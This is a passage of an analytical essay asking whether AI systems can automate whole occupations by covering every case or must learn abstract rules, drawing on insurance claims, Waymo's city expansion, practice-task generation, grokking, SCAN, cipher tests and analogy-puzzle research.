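A three-month delay raises the average from 6% to 12%. Monthly retraining would lower it only to 7%, compared with 1% without the delay. So once retraining is frequent, the insurer gains more by collecting examples faster than by training more often.

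The share of rules can differ from the share of claims, since one rule may govern half the claims and another hardly any. An insurer can also avoid the wait by putting the text of the new rule into the model's input. If the model then applies the rule correctly, it has made a modest kind of transfer, from a general statement to particular cases, so this isn't coverage in the strict sense. It also works only if somebody has written the rule down. A human clerk learns unwritten changes from colleagues' corrections, which a model with frozen weights doesn't retain.

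### Driverless cars in new cities

Chollet used a driverless car that needs new training for each city as his example of a skill for which training can't cover every case. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has since entered enough cities to test this claim.

Waymo's *Safe, Routine, Ready* (2025), a blog post about five new cities, describes how the company prepares its software for a new city. Engineers compare the software's driving there with a proven baseline, look for local peculiarities, and refine the AI "as needed". Waymo says these peculiarities are becoming fewer with every city. Andrej Karpathy, who used to lead Tesla's AI work, described more of the work involved in an essay that a Tesla owners' forum reposted as *Karpathy wrote an interesting blog*. He writes that Waymo has to set up a local operation, map the streets, and adjust how the car perceives and plans for unusual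 situations and local rules. He still considers the approach general and thinks it can extend to more and more places, but only with time and effort.

Waymo's expansion has sped up. CBS News' *Waymo's driverless taxis are now available in Dallas* reported that the company opened in four cities on one day in February 2026, bringing its total to 10 metropolitan areas. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo is starting robotaxi service in San Diego* (2026), Waymo had begun testing there earlier that year with a safety driver, and it planned to carry employees without a driver before opening to the public. In July, Waymo announced the same step for Las Vegas, Tampa and Denver. Compton's *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (2026) reported that the total had reached 14 cities by 2 September. Six weeks later, Waymo opened its San Diego service to anyone with the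 app.

In San Diego, it therefore took less than a year to go from the first tests with a safety driver to a service for everyone. We can't tell from this how much the software had to learn, because a responsible company would test a car in a new city even if it turned out to need no changes.

Waymo's remark about peculiarities is more informative, but it fits two explanations. The software may be applying general rules of driving to streets it hasn't seen. Or the company may be accumulating kinds of situation, so that each new city has fewer unseen kinds. Good and Turing's estimate would lead us to expect this even if the software never generalised from one kind to another. To decide between the two explanations, we would need to know how the car handled a kind of situation it had never seen, before the engineers refined anything.

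On either explanation, Chollet's claim is too strong if it means that each city requires a fresh start. Adding a city still has a cost, and people in the industry disagree about how to reduce it. Srikanth Thirumalai, a vice president at Waymo, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that putting cars on the road safely at scale takes more than better AI. Waymo has a head start of many years, so it would benefit if investors believed this. Alex Kendall, who runs the British competitor Wayve, relies more on generalisation. In *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, a podcast by the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, he said that a separate network for each application would overload his company, so one network has to generalise and adapt quickly. His argument, like the one about chief executives, is about cost.

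The prediction of superhuman driverless cars has held up well in some places. In its own analysis of five metropolitan areas up to June 2026, Waymo reported 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. But Waymo chooses where its cars go, and its service area in Las Vegas, for example, was only 24 square miles in October 2026. Karpathy also mentions that a human operator may occasionally need to rescue a car. Waymo has automated a great deal of driving by limiting the variety of situations its cars face and sending some of the remaining cases to people, as an insurer could with claims. This is enough to replace many drivers without automating the occupation everywhere.

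### Which work can developers turn into practice?

To learn office work, an AI system needs an equivalent of the test drive. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026), in *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, report that startups now build virtual workplaces, with an email inbox and a web browser, where an AI system can practise a job. They also cite news reports that Meta has begun recording its employees' mouse movements, keystrokes and screens to train agents, much as Patel had imagined two years earlier.

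Their Reinforcement Learning Feasibility Index estimates how much of each US occupation suits this treatment. Reinforcement learning is training by scored attempts, like the practice that coding agents get from unit tests. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink had a language model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, read the 17,951 task descriptions in the O*NET database. Tasks that need a body received zero, which ruled out 43.9% of those scored. The model rated the others from 1 to 10 on eight features that make practice feasible, such as whether software can cheaply simulate the setting. The index rescales the average of the eight ratings:

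index = (average rating − 1) / 9 × 100

Task variability had the lowest average rating, 4.4, on a scale where 10 means that every instance of the task has the same structure and 1 means that every instance is unique. Checking the result was next lowest at 5.2. Access to the necessary tools and whether the task produces something one can inspect were rated highest, both at 6.6. Among tasks that don't need a body, the variety of cases therefore looks like a greater obstacle than the difficulty of checking results, which gives some support to Chollet's side.

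Insurance claims clerks scored 70.18, the ninth-highest of 894 occupations. Executives scored lowest of any seniority level, averaging 34.2 compared with 42.9 for mid-level staff. This agrees with the argument about chief executives, but it may not be independent evidence. The language model that produced the scores was trained on many people's opinions about which jobs are hard to automate and may be reproducing them. Two other models produced nearly the same ranking of occupations, so the result doesn't depend on one model, though it could still be wrong.

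High variability alone also can't give a task a low score on the index. Each feature counts for one eighth, so a task with the lowest possible rating for variability and 10 for everything else would still score 87.5. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink think high variability makes learning harder but that training can overcome it. Chollet would say they are assuming the point in dispute, which is whether training can overcome it.

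They also told the annotating model to assume that training starts from a system with a broad understanding of language and the world. Practice would then adapt a system that already generalises to some extent, so a high score doesn't mean that examples of the task would be enough on their own. Current AI development combines the two approaches distinguished in 2020.

Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink point out that a practice environment is a fixed cost, which pays off only if the task comes up often enough. Suppose an environment for one kind of claim costs $200,000 and saves an insurer $10 per claim. The insurer needs 20,000 such claims to break even. Burst-pipe claims might reach that number quickly, but a kind that comes up 50 times a year would take 400 years. Developers could therefore stop adding tasks because of cost well before they ran out of examples, unless practice became much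 cheaper.

### Having a model write the exercises

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *WorkGenesis*, try to do so by having a language model build the practice tasks. The system takes an occupation's duties from O*NET and searches the web for real documents that someone in the job might use. It then writes a request from a manager, any missing supporting files, and a marking scheme to go with them. An AI agent attempts the task. Whenever the attempt loses a mark, the system judges whether the agent fell short or the task or marking scheme was faulty, and it repairs any faults. It discards the task if a fault remains after three rounds. In one finished example, a mechanical engineer has to recommend one of three safety guards for a metal-forming machine, with 12 files to consult and 42 marking criteria.

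The result was 20,000 tasks spread over 65 occupations, or about 300 each. A large model, GLM-5.2, worked through them, and Zhu and colleagues trained a much smaller model to imitate what it did. They then tried the smaller model on three existing tests of professional work:

| Test | Small model before | Small model after | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval (Elo rating) | 1053 | 1352 | 1510 |
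| APEX-Agents (tasks passed) | 13.4% | 25.2% | 29.7% |
| JobBench, main set (score) | 14.99 | 25.19 | 33.79 |

An Elo rating comes from head-to-head comparisons. On the usual scale, a lead of 299 points means the trained model would beat the version from before the training about 85% of the time. On GDPval, the only test for which Zhu and colleagues varied the amount of training, the rating was still rising when they reached 20,000 tasks.

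These are large gains on tests that the system didn't write, but they don't show far transfer, because the test occupations are close to ones it trained on. APEX-Agents tests the work of investment bankers, management consultants and corporate lawyers, and the 65 training occupations include financial analysts, management analysts and lawyers. Zhu and colleagues don't report separately how the model did in occupations it hadn't practised. A direct test would be to train on 55 of the occupations and measure how much the model improved in the other ten. If it improved about as much there, practice would be producing something general, and developers wouldn't need to cover every occupation.

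Some of what the model learned seems to be general. After training, its average number of steps per task rose from 24.5 to 44.6 on GDPval and more than doubled on JobBench. Zhu and colleagues attribute this partly to more checking, a habit that would help in almost any job. On APEX-Agents, however, the number of steps hardly rose while the pass rate nearly doubled, so there the model must have learned something other than persistence.

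The small model also scored below GLM-5.2 on all three tests. It learned by copying GLM-5.2, so the method can cheaply give a model an ability that another model already has, but it doesn't show how a system could acquire an ability that no available model has. If GLM-5.2 mishandles a certain kind of unusual case, the small model will probably learn to mishandle it too.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, raised a more general worry about training for particular tasks when Patel interviewed him in November 2025. He compared a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and masters every known technique with one who practises for only 100 hours and still does very well. Patel agreed that the second would probably have the better career. Sutskever said that current models are like the first student, but even more heavily drilled, and offered this as one reason they do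 so well on tests and then make elementary mistakes in real use.

The first student's weakness appears when he leaves the field he has practised, but a developer with enough money could train a model in the next field as well. The students presumably also differed in talent before they practised, so their story doesn't show that heavy practice *causes* poor transfer. Practice in 65 occupations may work differently from practice in one, and GPT-2 is some evidence that variety helps.

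### Jobs that nobody has done yet

Full automation includes jobs that arise later, for which there are no files to collect for training. David Autor, Caroline Chin, Anna Salomons and Bryan Seegmiller compared the US Census Bureau's lists of job titles over the decades and estimated that about 60% of American workers in 2018 held jobs whose titles didn't exist in 1940, such as wind turbine technician.

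If the change had been steady, jobs with older titles would have lost about 1.2% of their share of employment each year. If developers retrained a model annually with examples of every new job, it would then lack only about 0.6% of the work on average. This small gap suggests that new occupations appear slowly enough for coverage to keep up. But the titles are only a rough guide. Sommelier is also a recent addition to the list, although people had been choosing wine for restaurant guests long before it was added. Work can also change while its title stays the same, as it did for claims clerks, who did very different work in 1940 than in 2018.

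The more serious problem is that a new job has no examples to train on. The first people to maintain large wind turbines had no experienced colleagues to copy, so they used what they knew about other machines. A developer could later have trained a system on records of what they did. Once machines do all the work, no person will do a new job first, so a machine will have to start without examples. It can either adapt what it knows from related jobs, which is transfer, or try things and learn from the results.

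Trial and error could replace a good deal of transfer on tasks where attempts take few resources and can be checked quickly. For example, a system that designs turbine blades can test thousands in a simulator before anyone builds one, but there is no such simulator for a system that drafts the first insurance clause about drones.

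## Do deep networks learn abstract rules?

A machine that starts a new job without examples has to rely on what still applies from its earlier training, and a general rule would be the most useful thing to have. The third premise of the argument is that deep learning doesn't supply such rules. Test scores alone can't settle this, since a table of stored answers and a rule may produce the same score. Researchers have therefore examined the inner workings of trained networks to see how they compute an answer. They have also trained networks on data they made themselves, so they know exactly what is new in the test.

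### A network that learned to add

Power, Burda and colleagues studied the best-understood case in *Grokking* (2022), where they trained small networks on part of a table of sums or similar operations. A network could go from chance to perfect accuracy on the unseen part of the table long after it had memorised its examples. This delayed jump is the grokking that Chollet and Patel argued about.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what one such network had learned. Its task was addition on a clock with 113 hours, numbered 0 to 112, where counting past 112 returns to 0. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. It received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input indicated that 5 comes after 4.

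The network added by rotating. A clock with seven hours illustrates the method. Each hour is a seventh of a turn, or about 51.4 degrees. On this clock, 5 + 4 makes 9, which is the same as 2.

1. The network converts each number into the cosine and sine of its angle. For 5, at 257.1 degrees, these are −0.22 and −0.97. For 4, at 205.7 degrees, they are −0.90 and −0.43.
2. It combines them using two identities from school trigonometry:

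   cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B = (−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43) = −0.22

   sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B = (−0.97)(−0.90) + (−0.22)(−0.43) = 0.97

These are the cosine and sine of 102.9 degrees, the angle for 2. The network then gives each possible answer, with angle C, a score of cos(A + B − C). The score is 1 if C matches A + B and lower otherwise.

With only one such calculation, the neighbouring answers 1 and 3 score 0.62. On the 113-hour clock the neighbours would score 0.998, which is too close to 1 to be safe. The network therefore repeats the calculation at several frequencies, multiplying all the angles by a different whole number each time, and adds up the scores. On the seven-hour clock this gives:

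| Answer | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Frequency 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| 0 or 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| 5 or 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |

The waves reinforce each other only at the right answer and cancel out elsewhere. The real network relied on five frequencies. Nanda and colleagues found that deleting any one of them from the output sharply increased the network's error, while deleting everything except the five reduced it by 70%. Both results would be hard to explain if the researchers had merely found a pattern they were hoping to see.

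The researchers could also follow the method as it formed. In the first 1,400 passes through the training examples, the network memorised the answers. Over the next 8,000 passes, its test results hardly changed, but the rotation method was developing, and the network relied on it increasingly, even for sums it had memorised. Test accuracy jumped only in the third phase, when the network lost the memorised answers. The cause was weight decay, a common setting that shrinks all the weights slightly at every step. The rotation method survives this shrinking better because it needs smaller weights than memorisation does.

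Chollet told Patel that grokking is "memorization plus regularization", where regularisation is any pressure towards simpler solutions. In his account, the network starts with a table of answers and prunes it until it begins to generalise. His account is supported by Nanda and colleagues' finding that grokking didn't occur without weight decay or some other regularisation. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found grokking in linear regression and other models that aren't neural networks. They suggest that it can occur wherever both complexity and error guide the search for a solution.

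Pruning is a poor description of this network's training, though. The network built the rotation method while it still had the table of sums and discarded the table afterwards. Trimming a list of sums can't produce a set of rotations. Chollet granted Patel that the process leads to generalisation, so here too they disagree mainly about what to call it. The network has abstracted a single rule from thousands of sums. If the third premise says that gradient descent can never produce an abstract rule, this network is a counterexample.

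### From a clock to a job

We can infer much less about work from this result. The unseen sums came at random from the same table as the training sums, so the network only had to generalise locally, in Chollet's sense. The network has no input for the number 114, and it would need retraining for a clock of a different size. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which extends the analysis to related mathematical operations, describes the wave method as specific to this kind of addition.

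Grokking is also unreliable. *Too Big to Think* (2025) describes a network of about ten million weights trained on addition and subtraction for 1.5 million steps. It reached about 98% accuracy on problems like those in its training but stayed at 0% on a kind the researchers had held back. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports that as the clock gets bigger, a narrower range of model sizes groks consistently. On clocks of 193 hours or more, no size tested showed the delayed jump in all ten runs.

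*Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) reports that large language models memorise different parts of their training data at different times, rather than going through a single transition. Performance on related tests can still improve after the training error on a group of examples has levelled off, so something like grokking may happen piecemeal.

The clock experiment therefore shows that gradient descent can find a general rule when an exact one exists, the examples come from across its range, and training penalises memorising. Claims handling may meet none of these conditions. Researchers could check the network against all 12,769 sums, but an insurer has no complete table of claims. It would struggle to tell whether its model had found the principle behind "impact by vehicles" or a close approximation that fails on drones.

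### Jumping twice

An older dispute is about rules for combining parts. Anyone who understands "John saw Mary" also understands "Mary saw John". In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn called this property systematicity and argued that there is no reason to expect it in neural networks. A system built from symbols represents "John", "saw" and "Mary" as separate parts of the first sentence, so it can reuse them in the second. A network can handle the first sentence without representing these parts separately, so it may not be able to handle the second.

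Lake and Baroni (2017) tested the argument in *Generalization without Systematicity* with an experiment called SCAN. A network reads a command such as "jump left" and writes out the actions, in this case a left turn and a jump. The vocabulary has 13 words, which combine into 20,910 commands, including "jump around left after jump twice".

Lake and Baroni tested recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time and were then the standard for machine translation. Their results depended heavily on which commands they held back:

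| What was new in the test | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| A random fifth of the commands | 99.8% |
| Commands needing longer action sequences than any in training | 20.8% |
| "Turn left" combined with other words, after training on it alone | 90.3% |
| "Jump" combined with other words, after training on it alone | 1.2% |

The 1.2% is the best-known figure. The networks had learned "run twice", "walk twice" and "look twice", and had learned "jump" by itself, but they couldn't carry out "jump twice". They did better on "turn left" because the left-turn action also occurs in commands such as "walk left", so their training had already included it in combination with other actions. Even then the errors were odd, and one network could carry out "jump right and turn left twice" but failed on "jump right and turn left".

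A network improved gradually as it saw more examples. After training on eight different combinations with "jump", it got 38.3% of the others right, and after 32 it got 88.4%. A learner that had found the rule for "twice" should have needed no such examples. The number needed matters to an employer because 32 examples of a new verb are easy to produce, but 32 court rulings on drones could take decades.

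These results come from networks that almost nobody uses for language any more, and the test, SCAN, had weaknesses. In *Jump to better conclusions*, Bastings, Baroni and colleagues (2018) showed that SCAN doesn't always measure the kind of generalisation it was meant to. They reversed the task, so that a network had to work out the command from the actions, and found that success in one direction didn't guarantee success in the other.

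### Practice at learning small languages

Lake and Baroni suggested in their first paper that a network might learn to combine words if it trained on many different learning problems governed by similar rules. They tested this idea in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023), using a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models.

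Each training problem was a miniature language with its own invented words and rules. In one, "dax" means a red circle and "wif" a green one, while "fep" means that the circle before it appears three times, so "wif fep" means three green circles. The network received up to 14 phrases with their meanings and had to interpret new phrases, including combinations it hadn't seen. After 100,000 problems, the researchers froze the weights, so the network could learn another language only from the examples in its input.

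Twenty-five people who tried one of these languages gave the answer that follows from the rules 80.7% of the time. The network did so 82.4% of the time when it sampled its answers, and its most systematic version got everything right when it always chose the most likely answer. The network also made humanlike mistakes, but this is less surprising because Lake and Baroni had trained it on typical human mistakes. A similar method cut the error rate on the SCAN test with "jump" from 99.27% with ordinary training to 0.22%. Both results used the same kind of network, so the improvement came from the training.

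Two later papers dispute the result. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (Woydt, Wüst and colleagues, 2025) compared the training languages with 200 that Lake and Baroni had reserved for checking the network. Apart from which word or colour stood for what, 179 of the 200 used a combination of rules that had already occurred in training. The network might therefore have memorised the combinations and learned only to fill in the labels. It also made errors that are hard to explain if it had learned the rules. In its worst language it got 41% of the phrases right, often confusing the word for "twice" with the word for "three times".

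Because of the overlap, a high average can't rule out memorisation, though it doesn't prove it either. The 21 languages with new combinations would be more informative than the other 179. Lake and Baroni do report that their most systematic version inferred some rules absent from its training.

Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, found that the network struggles with rules even slightly outside those it had practised. No word in the training languages could produce more than eight circles, so "repeat five times" might occur in training but "repeat nine times" could not. Lake and Baroni had partly conceded this limitation. Their network failed every SCAN command that needed a longer sequence than it had trained on, and they wrote that the method works when the new *language* resembles the training languages, even if the phrases are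 new.

Goodale and Mascarenhas also object that reproducing a behaviour doesn't explain it. Suppose a language has only four sentences. A list of all four would be perfectly systematic, but it wouldn't explain why every speaker knows exactly those four. This objection matters a good deal for a theory of the human mind and less for an employer, although an explanation would give the employer some assurance about untested cases.

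For automation, the result means that developers no longer need examples of every phrase, but they do need to train the network on the right kinds of rule. Lake and Baroni chose those kinds themselves. An insurer could do something similar by training a model on thousands of invented policies with different definitions and exclusions. The model might then read next year's policy correctly, as long as the policy contained no new type of clause.

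### Slots inside a language model

*The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* reports that large language models also learn to combine new concepts from examples in their input, even though most of their training text isn't designed to teach this. Its tentative explanation is that, at a large enough scale, predicting the next word may amount to practice on many small learning problems, because a text often introduces a name or idea and then keeps using it.

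The simplest mechanism of this sort is the induction head. An attention head is a part of a transformer that picks out earlier words and passes on information about them. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) describes how two kinds of head work together to find an earlier use of the current word and predict that the same word will follow it again. If a letter mentions "Mrs Okonjo-Baptiste" once, the model can complete the name the next time it reads "Mrs". The rule works for any name because it refers only to positions. Kendiukhov reports a study of 34 models in which every model with more than one layer formed induction heads abruptly, early in training.

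Copying a name still involves particular words. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), Yukang Yang, Taylor Webb and colleagues looked for something more abstract. They gave models groups of three arbitrary words in which the third repeated the first, followed by an unfinished group. For example, after "lup dax lup" and "fep wug fep", the correct continuation of "zib mot" is "zib".

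Yang and colleagues found that attention heads in the early layers label each word by its role, roughly "first kind" or "other kind", based on how it relates to its neighbours. Heads in the middle layers predict the next label in the pattern, and heads in later layers retrieve the word with that label. To test whether these heads produce the model's answers, the researchers copied the heads' activity from one prompt into another, and the answers tended to change as expected.

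This is as close to a variable as anyone could reasonably expect from a network, and nobody built it in. It also answers part of Fodor and Pylyshyn's complaint, since the role and the word that fills it are partly separate inside the model. However, sameness is about the simplest relation there is. To connect the drone's operator with a car's driver, a model has to represent what operators and drivers are responsible for, as well as have slots for them. Finding the slots also doesn't show that the model uses them on a claim form, where a familiar phrase might prompt an answer without them.

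### Rules that nobody stated

In these experiments, all the examples are in the prompt, whereas a new employee more often picks up unwritten rules from cases spread over months. Johannes Treutlein, Dami Choi and colleagues tested a version of this in *Connecting the Dots* (2024). They gave OpenAI models further training on statements of the distance between a known city and a place called only "City 50337". No single statement is enough to locate the place, but together they fit only Paris. After training, a model could say that City 50337 was Paris and answer other questions about it, with no distances in the prompt and without reasoning in writing first.

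The same method worked for some other hidden facts. For example, models that had seen only individual inputs and outputs of a mathematical function could sometimes write down its definition. Treutlein and colleagues found the ability unreliable, especially in smaller models and for complicated structures. The models already knew about Paris, so they had to find an existing concept that fitted the evidence, which is easier than forming a new one. Much of a claims clerk's inference is probably also of this easier kind.

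Another experiment on further training suggests the ability is less consistent. In 2023 Lukas Berglund and colleagues trained models on invented facts such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*". The models could then say what Hawthorne had composed but couldn't name the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*. The researchers called this the reversal curse. When the fact was in the prompt, models could use it in both directions. So a model may combine hundreds of distances into one conclusion and still fail to reverse a single fact learned in training, which makes its performance on one kind of inference a poor guide to its performance on another.

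### Words that resemble other words

English speakers turn adjectives into nouns by adding "-ness" or "-ity". Adjectives ending in "-ish" take "-ness" ("selfishness"), and those ending in "-able" usually take "-ity" ("availability"), but those ending in "-ive" and "-ous" can take either. A speaker who meets an invented adjective could choose the suffix by applying a rule about endings or by comparing the adjective to particular words they know.

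In a 2025 paper, *Derivational morphology reveals analogical generalization in large language models*, Valentin Hofmann and colleagues tested how the language model GPT-J generalises. They gave it invented adjectives and compared its choices of ending with the predictions of two simpler programs, one that learns rules and one that judges by similarity to stored words. Both programs predicted the regular endings well, but the similarity program matched GPT-J better on the variable ones. GPT-J's preferences on real words also depended on how often each form appeared in its training text, which suggests that it had kept traces of individual words.

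"Analogy" has a weaker sense here than in the drone case, because the model compares the forms of words and doesn't need to carry relations over between unlike things. The finding fits Chollet's picture of a large store of examples with a measure of similarity. But the rotation network shows that similar training can also produce an exact rule, and the difference may depend on what is being learned. Modular addition has a rule without exceptions, whereas no clean rule determines whether an adjective ending in "-ive" takes "-ness" or "-ity", so a model that applied one strictly would do worse. Claims decisions probably involve both kinds of task. Calculating a payout follows an exact rule, while judging what counts as "reasonable care" is more like choosing between "-ness" and "-ity".

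### Shifting the alphabet

Chollet described to Patel a test of whether a model has learned a rule or only some instances of it. In a shift cipher, every letter moves the same number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 3, "cat" becomes "fdw". Chollet said that language models could decode shifts of 3 or 5, which are common in examples online, but failed on a shift of 9. He argued that if they had learned the general method, they could decode any shift.

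*Embers of Autoregression*, a 2023 study by Thomas McCoy and colleagues, had measured much the same thing. GPT-4 decoded messages far better when the letters were shifted by 13, which internet forums have long used to hide spoilers, than when they were shifted by a rarely used number. Even with the common shift, it decoded 51% of messages that were likely English sentences but only 13% of unlikely strings of words. The size of the shift and the likelihood of the message would make little difference to a person who decodes by counting along the alphabet.

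A model that fails on a shift of 9 may still have the general method, though. In 2024, Akshara Prabhakar, Thomas Griffiths and McCoy asked GPT-4 to write out its decoding one letter at a time. It then decoded many rare shifts, which it could hardly have done from stored examples of each. Accuracy still peaked at 13, and it fell for shifts that needed more counting, as one would expect if each step risked an error. They concluded that GPT-4 used both memorisation and error-prone reasoning. GPT-4 seems to have had the general method in part, whereas Chollet's argument assumes that a system either has it or doesn't.

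OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, was trained to work through a problem at length before answering. When McCoy and colleagues gave it their old tests in late 2024, the gap in its performance between common and rare versions of a task had mostly closed, though it still did somewhat better when the answer was a likely piece of text. Chollet's example from June 2024 was therefore out of date within months. A model that can run code can decode the message even more easily by writing a short program in which the shift is a variable, though it is debatable whether the network then has the rule.

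### Imitating answers or finding them

The change from GPT-4 to o1 was largely in training. Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to reproduce supplied answers, whereas reinforcement learning scores the model's own attempts. Tianzhe Chu, Yuexiang Zhai and colleagues compared the two methods in a 2025 paper and summarized their finding in its title, *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*.

One of their tasks was a card game in which the player combines four cards by arithmetic to make 24. During training, jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10. In the test they counted as 11, 12 and 13, and the instructions said so. In a second task the model followed directions through city streets. It trained with compass directions and then had to act in terms of left and right. Chu and colleagues report these results for the text versions:

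| Accuracy under the changed rule | Before | After reinforcement learning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Street directions | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |

The fine-tuned model had learned the old rule so firmly that it failed to apply the new one. Reinforcement learning avoided this problem, but a score of 15% does not show mastery of a card game. Reinforcement learning also required fine-tuning first, so that the model would give its answers in a usable form.

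The title's claim is probably too broad. Later in 2025, Xiaofeng Lin and colleagues reexamined the card game in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* and traced much of the failure to using the same instructions throughout training. If every example says "kings count as 10", a model can learn to answer correctly without using that instruction. When they varied the instructions during training, fine-tuned models followed new rules well, and adding worked-out reasoning to the examples helped them with harder versions of the task. This fits Lake and Baroni's finding with their miniature languages, where changing the rules from one problem to the next forced the network to look them up.

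Reinforcement learning may also add less than it seems to. Yang Yue and colleagues asked in 2025 whether it gives models new abilities. The trained models solved more problems than their base models on a single attempt, but the base models caught up and often went ahead when given many attempts at each problem. On this evidence, reinforcement learning mainly made the models more likely to choose a method they could already find. That could still be very useful to an insurer, which wants a claim settled correctly the first time, but it is less likely to help with a claim that needs a method the model doesn't have.

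The card game resembles office work more than the clock does, because it changes the meaning of a term and includes the change in writing, as a new edition of a policy does. An insurer could run the same experiment on its own files. It would train one model with a fixed definition of "vehicle" and another with definitions that vary from claim to claim, then give both a definition that includes drones and check which model applies it.

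## How well do AI systems do on tests of abstraction and analogy?

Researchers can change one rule of a card game, such as by counting kings as 13. In the letter puzzles, they can change the alphabet, so a model can't rely on having read many times that d follows c. These experiments led to a long dispute over whether language models can make analogies.

### Scrambled alphabets

The dispute began with *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, in which Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak (who had run the fortress-and-tumour experiments with Gick) and Hongjing Lu gave GPT-3 and 57 students the same letter puzzles. The puzzles used six kinds of change, such as replacing the last letter with the next one, deleting a repeated letter or sorting a jumbled string. Harder puzzles added as many as three complications, such as doubled letters or reverse order. GPT-3 beat the students' average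 on most types of puzzle, although the students' scores varied widely. The researchers concluded that an ability to reason by analogy had emerged in GPT-3 without direct training.

However, letter puzzles had been in print for decades, so GPT-3 might have learned from examples. In *Response*, Hodel and West (2023) scrambled the alphabet and used bigger steps between letters. GPT-3 then did much worse, while people still did well.

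Martha Lewis and Mitchell then ran a larger test in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They moved 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters to new places, or replaced the alphabet with a row of arbitrary symbols, and gave the models the new order along with each puzzle. For example, if b and u trade places, the alphabet begins a, u, c, d, e. Changing "a u c d" to "a u c e" then follows the familiar rule of replacing the last letter with the next, so "i j k l" should become "i j k m". They also recruited 263 people online. Averaged over the ordinary and altered alphabets, the shares of correct answers were:

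| Twists added | People | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4% | 48.8% | 35.0% | 45.2% |
| One | 35.8% | 33.3% | 17.5% | 27.1% |
| Two | 31.7% | 19.4% | 13.1% | 21.9% |
| Three | 26.0% | 16.0% | 7.8% | 19.5% |

(GPT-3's figure for one twist flatters it, because the model was no longer available when Lewis and Mitchell tried those puzzles with symbols.)

With no twists, people did about equally well on every alphabet, but the models did much worse once the alphabet changed, and worst on symbols. With three twists, both did badly on every alphabet. People got only about a quarter of those puzzles right, so a model's failure on them is weak evidence that it lacks something people have.

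### Was it only counting?

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that puzzles with a scrambled alphabet test counting as well as analogy. To find the letter two places after f in an unfamiliar order, a solver has to count along a list, and language models were bad at counting. They gave GPT-4 such puzzles with and without the ability to write and run code. In one puzzle, the alphabet began x, y, l, k, w, b, f, z, t. The example changed "q a h v" to "q a h m", and GPT-4 had to change "k w b f" in the same way. It wrote a short program to look up each letter's position, found that the last letter in the example had moved two places, and moved f two places to get "k w b t".

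Without code, GPT-4 did significantly worse than the nearly 200 people who tried the puzzles, but its accuracy with code didn't differ significantly from theirs. This is good evidence that counting had held it back, though GPT-4 with code still got 50 of 120 puzzles wrong.

In 23 of those 50 errors, GPT-4 had applied a different rule that also fitted the example. For instance, the change from "x k l y w" to "x y l k w" in the alphabet above could be sorting the letters or swapping the second and fourth, and these rules give different answers for the next string. People's errors also fitted an alternative rule about as often, in 39% of cases in Lewis and Mitchell's data. On one type of puzzle, though, GPT-4 failed nine times out of ten because it treated the letters as going up in steps of one and never ran code to check. Webb and colleagues take this as further evidence of trouble with counting,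 but recognising that a puzzle requires counting is arguably part of solving it.

Two of Lewis and Mitchell's other results are hard to explain by counting alone. The models could usually name the letter that follows a given one in the altered alphabets. Lewis and Mitchell also tested grids of numbers modelled on Raven's matrices, which don't involve a scrambled list. When the missing number was in its usual place, the bottom right, GPT-4 got 81% right and people 72%. When they moved the gap, people got 77% and GPT-4 only 48%, although in a separate check GPT-4 could always tell where the gap was. A model can fill a gap at the end by continuing the text, but to fill an earlier gap it must also use the numbers that come afterwards. Lewis and Mitchell also asked for the answer alone, so GPT-4 could not work through the grid in writing.

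GPT-4's answers also depended on the order of the options. Given a story and two candidates for the better analogy, it chose correctly for 16 of 18 stories when the right candidate came first and for 11 when it came second. An insurer could hardly accept a system whose decision depended on which of two old claims it read first.

### Letter puzzles and riddles since GPT-4

Lewis and Mitchell left models trained for reasoning to later studies. The later evidence on letter puzzles is patchy. Petersen and colleagues describe an experiment by Musker and others in which Claude 3 matched people on analogies that involved meaning as well as letters, while GPT-4 and Llama-405B fell short. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) covers much smaller models, which had to apply a rule after seeing worked examples in the ordinary alphabet. With two examples, the models could usually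 replace the last letter with the next one in the alphabet, but replacing the first letter with the previous one in the alphabet was harder. A Gemma model got the first letter right only 23.6% of the time, though it copied the unchanged last letter perfectly. It could evidently identify which part of the string to leave alone but was bad at stepping backwards through the alphabet.

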